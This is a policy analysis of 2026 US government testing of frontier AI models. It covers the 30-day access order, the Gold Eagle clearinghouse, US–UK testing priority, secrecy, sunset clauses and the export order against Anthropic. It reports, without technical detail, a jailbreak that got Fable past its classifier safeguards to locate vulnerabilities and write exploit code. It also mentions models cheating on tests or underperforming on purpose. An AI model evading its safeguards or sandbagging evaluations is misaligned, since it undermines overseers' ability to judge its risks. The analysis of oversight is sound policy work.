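A threshold that is too high lets a dangerous model reach customers without review. One that is too low gives the government access to models that pose little danger. The NSA has its own reasons for wanting to see capable models early, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A list of the models that passed and failed would let outsiders start to look for either error, but the order does not require anyone to publish one.

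Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Officials would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services for its own use. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

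Those contracts are also a weakness of the proposal. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so a centre would be checking part of its own sponsor. It would have useful independence from the developers, but less from the NSA, whose judgement Liu wants it to check. Delay may also be a bigger problem than Liu allows. Designation comes before the 30 days of government access, so each day an assessor takes could push back a launch, and a developer that finds this too slow can leave, because the scheme is voluntary.

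Liu also complains that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so outsiders can't tell why one organisation gets a model early and another does not. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models, but he gives no rule for choosing among them. Liu suggests that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, should publish criteria based on an organisation's function, such as whether it maintains software that many hospitals depend on. This looks like the easier reform, since the criteria would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests a model. Publishing them would also help developers answer the suspicion that they choose their best customers as partners.

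### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Models that are good at finding software flaws can overwhelm the people who have to fix those flaws. Section 2(d) of the order therefore required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days late.

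In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold (2026) reports how a White House official described the clearinghouse's work to reporters. AI companies, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure use it to coordinate their searches, so that two teams do not scan the same program for the same flaws. Participants then confirm that each reported flaw is real, and engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent and work on repairs. Gold also notes that volunteers with little time or money often maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use.

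A made-up example shows where the clearinghouse could help such volunteers. Suppose three companies scan the same open-source program and each reports 100 flaws, 80 that all three found and 20 that only it found. The 300 reports then contain 140 different flaws. If the clearinghouse merges the duplicates and finds that a quarter of the 140 are false alarms, the volunteers receive 105 confirmed flaws. At 15 repairs a week, they still need seven weeks to fix them. The clearinghouse has saved them a lot of reading, but unless it also supplies engineers, it helps with the repairs mainly by putting the dangerous flaws first.

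The clearinghouse cannot order companies to fix flaws. At a Senate hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner said that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of an earlier draft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the clearinghouse's deadline from 90 days to 30 (FedScoop, *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). Warner's concern applies most to a company that finds a repair expensive and expects its customers never to learn of the flaw.

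The main risk is that dangerous details will leak, because a list of serious, unrepaired flaws is exactly what an attacker wants. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect this information, which agency would run the initiative from day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the main federal legal protections for businesses that share cybersecurity information ran only until September 30, 2026. Unless Congress extended them, companies would have had a reason to withhold information less than three months after the launch.

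It is still unclear whether Gold Eagle works. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts in August thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. The White House declined to name the participating companies at the launch, and there appear to be no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed or how many repairs it has sped up. The most useful figures would be the time from report to repair, before and after the launch, and the share of flaws that attackers exploited before they were repaired. Britain's experience suggests that finding flaws is easier than repairing them. In October its AI minister said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that work was continuing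 to shorten patching times.

### Which government tests first

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK* (Koopman, 2026) covered it in the London newspaper City AM on September 25. A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure American systems before allies received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

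A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government emphasised UK AISI's close work with Washington and the companies and said no country could tackle the risks alone, but did not address the request. OpenAI declined to comment. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in the September letter about Mythos 5.1 to a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

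UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American government, which may well have tested it first, so the British test does not necessarily contradict the American official's account of a standing policy. A British test that comes second can still be good if enough time remains.

If a developer has a model ready for testing 40 days before launch and American officials use 30 of them, UK AISI has ten left. The staff's work would be a bigger obstacle than computing time. A typical attempt on the institute's hardest simulated network takes less than two days, and testers can run several at once, but the staff also have to read the records, look for cheating, write up their findings and persuade the developer to change something. They would be doing this in the last days before launch, when changes are hardest to make.

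The government that tests first also has time to protect its own networks while its ally, which may run the same software, does not know of the danger. The second tester gets a version closer to the one customers will use and can check whether earlier repairs worked. But it can offer a reliable second opinion only if the first government cannot block its test. In September the American government tried to control whether and when a British test could happen, although it was not a party to Britain's memoranda with the companies.

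Security is an argument for a short American lead, because every extra organisation with access to a model without safeguards is another target for thieves. But Britain is a close ally, and its testers can work on a model that never leaves the developer's machines, so the added risk seems small. This risk would justify a delay of days more easily than an indefinite one.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the American government had dropped the request, and Narayan, the British minister, announced the next day that UK AISI would keep its access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to NDTV Profit, the Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. No text of the new understanding appears to be public, so outsiders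 cannot tell whether American agencies still go first. Britain had to rely on lobbying and the summit because its memoranda gave it no enforceable right to access.

### What the public can find out

The White House had still not published its August framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or say that one took place, so developers can mention a review when it suits them. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the reviewers found. A company that says nothing may have skipped the review or done badly in it.

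The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

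Much of the argument over this secrecy is about what the tests are for. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that they are meant to earn public trust, which a secret evaluation cannot do. Secrecy also leaves people wondering whether a company won approval through political connections or lost it for lack of them. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes the tests mainly as a way for the government to learn early what new models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence, which officials would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also doubts that anyone can truly certify a model as safe.

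The order fits the columnist's view better, because it focuses on cybersecurity and does not provide for a certificate. But a government that treats the tests as confidential intelligence cannot also use them to reassure the public. The need for a head start does not justify hiding everything, either. Homeland Security News Wire accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, and proposes narrow restrictions for those details. The table is a rough attempt to apply that approach.

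| Information | Main harm from publishing it | When publication would be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Names of developers that took part | Reveals launch plans | After the model's release |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Immediately |
| General meaning of "covered frontier model" | Very little | Immediately |
| Exact threshold | Lets a developer adjust a model to score just below it | After officials replace it |
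| Benchmark questions | Reveals classified methods and lets developers train on them | Rarely, and never while in use |
| Record of a successful attack | Helps others repeat it | After users have installed the repair, if at all |
| A developer's technical explanations | Reveals trade secrets | Only with the developer's consent |

Britain has found a workable middle course, publishing figures from which the public can learn a good deal about the danger but which give attackers almost no help. In December 2025 UK AISI published the first of its Frontier AI Trends Reports, based on two years of testing, and the government planned to publish the reports regularly. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture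 yet*.

### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it had stopped by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. It also reported that the centre's director lost his job in April within days of his appointment, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been filling in since.

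The centre's chain of command has also become less clear. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so the details are uncertain.

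Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. It could also publicise an unflattering result about a company it dislikes, and this administration has already fought with Anthropic. There is no publicly known case of interference with the centre's findings, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing one as long as the centre publishes nothing.

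Others see an advantage in moving closer to Trump, because the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money, both of which it needs. Its findings are not binding, so they matter only if someone with power acts on them. The September request to OpenAI and Anthropic showed that Cairncross's office is willing to press developers over who gets a model. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it sees some value in the tests, although it may also prefer a cooperative testing centre to a regulator.

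Reporting need not be informal to have these advantages. A written arrangement could give the White House the same findings just as quickly, while recording who may see a draft, ask for changes or delay publication. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, raises a further concern about who is now in charge. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new AI task force, and also appointed the Pentagon's chief technology officer to it. Toh believes these appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

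UK AISI is also part of a government department, yet it told Parliament which model it had not received and published unflattering findings about Astra, so a tester can be close to politicians and still speak openly.

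## Time limits, renewal and withdrawal

How much testers can find and report depends on how long they have with each model, how long the testing agreement lasts, and how much notice a party must give before leaving it. Executive Order 14409 offers the government up to 30 days with a model, but it sets no expiry date for the scheme and no notice period for a developer that wants to leave.

### How 90 days became 30

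The order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model, and it includes no reason for that number. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns.

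Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thought the rest of the order was substantially the same as the draft, and that companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary scheme would later become mandatory. The shorter period saves developers less time than it seems to, because the order covers models still under development, so a company that gives officials access while it finishes its own tests may face little or no delay.

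The order allows the government up to 30 days of access, so a developer can offer five days and stay within its terms, and officials have no right to more. The period is counted back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so the developer chooses when it ends. The Federal Register text does not provide for extra time if testers find something alarming late in the period. It also leaves open whether the government keeps its access while the partners have the model and the public does not. The unpublished framework that officials finished in August may deal with both points.

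Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt on UK AISI's hardest simulated network took 42.6 hours. If every attempt took that long and the testers ran ten at a time, they could finish 42 attempts in about nine days.

The short period mostly rules out work that testers cannot prepare in advance. If a model behaves unexpectedly, they have no time to build a new test for that behavior; UK AISI needed five months to build that simulated network. METR took 11 weeks to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. OpenAI found new kinds of failure in one of its models only after staff had started using it for long tasks. Testers also cannot check a fix before the period ends if they report a flaw on day 20 and the developer needs two weeks to fix it.

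With 90 days, testers could have checked that repair and run an inquiry as long as METR's, though they still could not have built the network. Fourteen days would have been very tight. METR had Claude Opus 5.5 for the same length of time, ten business days, and ran five tasks.

A well-funded tester can make up for some of this by assigning more people, but CAISSI is not well funded. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which comes to about $820,000 for all its work over 30 days. The NSA, which decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, is far larger, but it mainly needs to know about cyberattacks. Thirty days therefore looks long enough to decide whether a model passes a known cyber threshold, but too short to find out what else might be wrong with it.

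### What happens when an agreement runs out

A sunset clause ends an agreement or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. It lets people accept terms for a few years that they would refuse to accept permanently. Its most important part is the default, which is what happens if the date arrives before the parties agree on what comes next.

If an agreement lapses by default, cooperation stops unless the parties renew it. This strengthens whichever party can better do without the agreement. In joint testing that is probably the developer, which can still launch its model, while the government loses early access to it. But the developer may also lose the government's promises of confidentiality.

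Under automatic renewal, the agreement continues for another term unless a party objects by a deadline. Nobody loses access because the parties forgot to renew, but a clause written for models the developer no longer sells can also stay in force because nobody reviewed it.

A third possibility is that the old terms stay in force until the parties replace them. Under American labour law, an employer generally has to keep most terms of an expired union contract in place while the two sides bargain. Testing would never stop under this default, but a party that likes the old terms would have little reason to finish the talks.

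The texts of the American testing agreements are not public, so outsiders do not know which default, if any, applies to them. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in place through a change of president until CAISI renegotiated them. That resembles the labour-law rule, except that nothing seems to have obliged either side to continue. The executive order has no sunset clause and lasts until a president revokes it. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, so developers might reasonably treat January 2029, when Trump's term ends, as a possible expiry date for the current order.

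### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a good test of lapse as a default, because it also supports voluntary cooperation between companies and the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and exempts that sharing from antitrust liability and the shared information from public-records requests. Section 1510 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code put the act in force from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025.

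Congress missed that date during a government shutdown. The main sources for what followed are Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) and, for the latest renewal, ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (2026).

| Period | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force for its original term |
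| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force after a first renewal |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force after a second renewal |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force after a third renewal |

The sunset clause mostly failed to make Congress reconsider the act, although forcing such a review is the main argument for sunset clauses. Before the first lapse, several members had introduced bills, some of which would have changed the act's substance. But Congress only replaced one date with another, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explained. Inside Privacy described the second renewal the same way. All three renewals were part of government funding bills, which had to pass for other reasons.

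Much of the delay comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants a long-term renewal to address his concerns about free speech. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes him as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts. Because the act has a sunset clause, Paul can hold out until it lapses, whereas he would have needed a majority to change a permanent law. A single official or executive could likewise block the renewal of a testing agreement that lapses by default.

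It is less clear how much harm the lapses did. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act, though some may have kept sharing information out of habit despite their lawyers' concerns. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but companies deciding what to share in October 2025 could not have counted on that.

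Under section 1510(b), the act still applies to actions companies took under it before the expiry date, and to information obtained through those actions. A company that shared a report in August 2025 therefore kept its protection in October. A testing agreement needs a similar clause. Without one, a cautious developer would stop handing over sensitive material some weeks before the agreement ended, so the last tests would be the worst.

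An arrangement with no expiry date can also depend on a law that has one. Industry associations wrote to House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, was "fundamentally at risk" if the act expired, and that the administration had made this clear. The associations were lobbying for renewal, so they had reason to stress the danger. Still, companies deciding in the autumn of 2026 whether to report flaws to Gold Eagle could rely on legal protection for only about ten weeks.

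In early November, business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The renewal would extend the law's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). By mid-November the defence bill was itself in doubt, because Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and Republicans had little time left in control (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Without taking a side, the Congressional Research Service says that a short extension gives Congress time to see how the law works alongside newer rules, while a long one gives companies more certainty.

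### A testing programme with a seven-year life

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would for a limited time require testing of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025. Developers of these systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

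Under the sunset clause in section 5(d), the programme ends seven years after the bill becomes law unless Congress renews it. The senators seem to have wanted a replacement well before then. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and then update it at least once a year. This improves on the 2015 act, which gave Congress a deadline but no proposal to vote on. Congress could still ignore the plan, in which case the default would be expiry, as it was under the 2015 act.

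The sunset clause ends the programme created by section 5 but not the developers' duties in section 4, which have no end date. Section 4 bans developers from releasing an advanced system unless they are taking part in the programme. Read literally, the bill would therefore ban all such releases once the programme ended, because nobody could take part. A court would probably avoid that result by deciding that the duties had ended too, but one extra line in the bill would settle the question.

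The bill also has no equivalent of section 1510(b). If the programme ended, the Department of Energy might still hold developers' weights and training data, and the bill has no rule on returning, protecting or destroying them. The lack of such a rule could matter more to a developer than the length of the programme.

The bill's provisions have not taken effect. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

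### Notice before leaving

A notice period gives the other side time to prepare for a departure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) contains the most detailed discussion of exit from an AI agreement, though it concerns a much more ambitious arrangement than joint testing. Finke considers a hypothetical treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap or end the treaty.

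Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in his order of importance. Accuracy is how well a condition captures whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies or states try to manipulate it. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks. Verifiability means all parties can tell whether the condition has been met. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

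He rates a fixed term high on verifiability and precedent, medium on sovereignty and low on accuracy. Anyone can check whether the term has ended, but the end date has no connection to whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to race ahead, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

Many arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its highest interests. Finke rates such clauses high on sovereignty, medium on precedent and low on accuracy and verifiability, since a state largely decides for itself what is extraordinary. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not recognise its departure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing terrorists and rogue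 states.

Finke would nevertheless keep such a clause, with four months' notice. He bases that number on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice. Finke admits the notice period would have to change if construction became faster.

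Overall, he recommends a five-year treaty that creates an organisation to work out when the cap can safely rise. If the members cannot agree on the organisation's proposals by the end of the five years, they can extend the treaty for two years or let it expire.

Some of this applies to testing agreements between a government and a company. A company also has an incentive to wait for an agreement to expire, and that incentive may be stronger because the company could avoid a test by holding a model back for a few weeks. The parties could also start with provisional terms while somebody works out better ones, which is how the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is structured. It would also help to require a party that leaves to give its reasons, because a claim that its secrets leaked from the other party's laboratory is much easier to check than a claim that a nation's supreme interests are threatened.

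Finke's reasoning about sovereignty mostly does not apply to testing agreements between companies and governments. A state that leaves a treaty escapes its obligations, but a company that leaves a testing agreement is still subject to the government's other powers. A company also does not need the right to withdraw in case a rival outside the agreement catches up, because a test delays its launch by weeks at most and does not limit what it may build.

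The four-month figure doesn't carry over either, at least not for Finke's reason. He wants notice short enough to protect the party that leaves. In joint testing, the party left behind needs the protection, so the notice period should depend on how long it would take to finish any current test, return confidential material and look at the next model. Thirty days might cover the current test. Four months would often cover a new model as well. If OpenAI had given four months' notice when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the agreement would still have applied when UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

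A notice period is useful only if it is binding. Finke explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal. But if a non-binding memorandum has no exit clause, any party can leave immediately. Anthropic was able to withhold Mythos 5.1 without leaving its arrangement with Britain.

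### Fixed dates and capability triggers

The right length for any of these periods depends on how fast the models change. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, the time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months.

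| Period | Where it comes from | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Request from some in industry | 8% |
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | 19% |
| 90 days | May draft of the order | 67% |
| 4 months | Finke's notice period | 2-fold |
| 1 year | Minimum frequency of plan updates in the 2025 bill | 8-fold |
| 2 years | Finke's proposed extension | 64-fold |
| 7 years | Sunset clause in the 2025 bill | About 2 million-fold |

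The last row shows that a seven-year term is far longer than anyone can sensibly extrapolate, and it should not be read as a forecast. Growth of 19% over 30 days is smaller than the uncertainty in most capability measurements, so a 30-day test will rarely be out of date when it finishes. But the trend describes the best models over time, and any one developer's progress comes in jumps, so a new model could appear the day after the test ends.

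Suppose a government and a developer sign an agreement when the best model can complete 20-hour tasks. After 30 days, the best model can complete tasks of about 24 hours. After a year it can complete 160-hour tasks, or four working weeks, and after two years 1,280-hour tasks, or about eight months of full-time work. Rules about supervision and safeguards that suited the 20-hour model may make little sense for the later ones. If the parties wait two years to review the terms, they will have spent most of that time working under rules written for a different kind of system.

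Nobody can argue about whether a fixed date has arrived. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies that had signed the White House's AI accord agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, but on January 1 anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor. However, a fixed date doesn't adjust to the pace of change. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold between yearly reviews. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow about 3.3-fold, and there might be little to discuss at the review.

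The alternative is to hold a review when a capability passes an agreed level, for example each time the task length has quadrupled, so that the parties do not have to predict the pace of progress. Reviews would then happen every eight months at a four-month doubling time, every six months if the doubling time falls to three months, and every 14 months if it rises to seven.

The weakness of a capability trigger, however, is that it depends on measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. If the trigger were set at 40 hours, the high estimate would lead to an immediate review, while the low estimate would put the review about seven months away at Anthropic's rate of growth.

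A trigger is also open to manipulation. The developer decides which model to submit and when, and could keep a stronger one for internal use. A model might also underperform in the test. Finke points out that nobody yet has a way to specify capability levels that withstands attempts to get round it. A trigger based on task length might also not detect an important change, such as a model becoming much better at cyberattacks while its general abilities barely improved. And a trigger works only while testing continues, so if the agreement lapsed, the government would no longer know when a review was due.

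It therefore seems sensible to hold the review when task length has quadrupled or a year has passed, whichever comes first. At the current pace, task length would quadruple first, after eight months. If the measurements failed or the parties could not agree on them, the review would still happen after twelve months. The old terms should stay in force while the parties negotiate, but only for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, so that neither side can prolong them by stalling. If the talks failed, the agreement would lapse, and a clause like section 1510(b) would continue to protect whatever the developer had already handed over.

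## What happens when a government uses its own powers during cooperation

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a power from outside the testing agreements, and as a result Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable to almost everyone for most of the month. The department's testing centre had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years. No testing agreement expired that month, and neither side gave notice that it was leaving one.

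### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Fable was available to the general public, while Mythos was limited to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not break down the hours by tester or claim that any official had approved the launch.

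Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the part of the letter that News Times (2026) published, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), estimates the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for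 everyone. As worded, the order also covered the British officials who had just helped test Fable.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the government's side, which came from David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he replied that assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P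 Global (2026). He did not make clear whether CAISI had examined the Amazon technique before Lutnick sent the letter.

Anthropic replied on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and did not say how many attempts each model needed. It had also left the exploit code out of its first description of what the technique produced. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

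The government had a better argument than the particular flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable uses the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Officials could reasonably worry that a technique that got past the safeguards once would work on something more dangerous.

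Anthropic responds that it had built in a safety margin. Its classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get past them and still reach only harmless material. Anthropic believes this is what happened here. The dispute was therefore about whether the Amazon technique could be extended beyond the margin, a technical question that CAISI was well placed to answer.

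### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei, who had often clashed with the administration, kept out of the way to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

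On June 26, Lutnick partly relented and let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable stayed offline. The approved list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

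He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public.

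Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators, share its reports on malicious use with the government before publishing them, and contribute computing power to government research.

Anthropic's technical fix was comparatively modest. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as grounds for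 an emergency order.

### An export without a shipment

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect without public consultation, and Kessler told the House committee that, unlike licence applications, they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

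It is doubtful that the law allowed this letter. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive its weights, only answers to their questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the model. In 2016 BIS itself explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. In addition, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, while his order applied to foreigners from every country.

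Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. Anthropic has often warned of this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. He considers the legal framework at least plausible, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

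One company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review, so a lawsuit by Anthropic would have been harder to win than one against an ordinary regulation. It would also have been slow, and Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing.

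### Which clause could have helped

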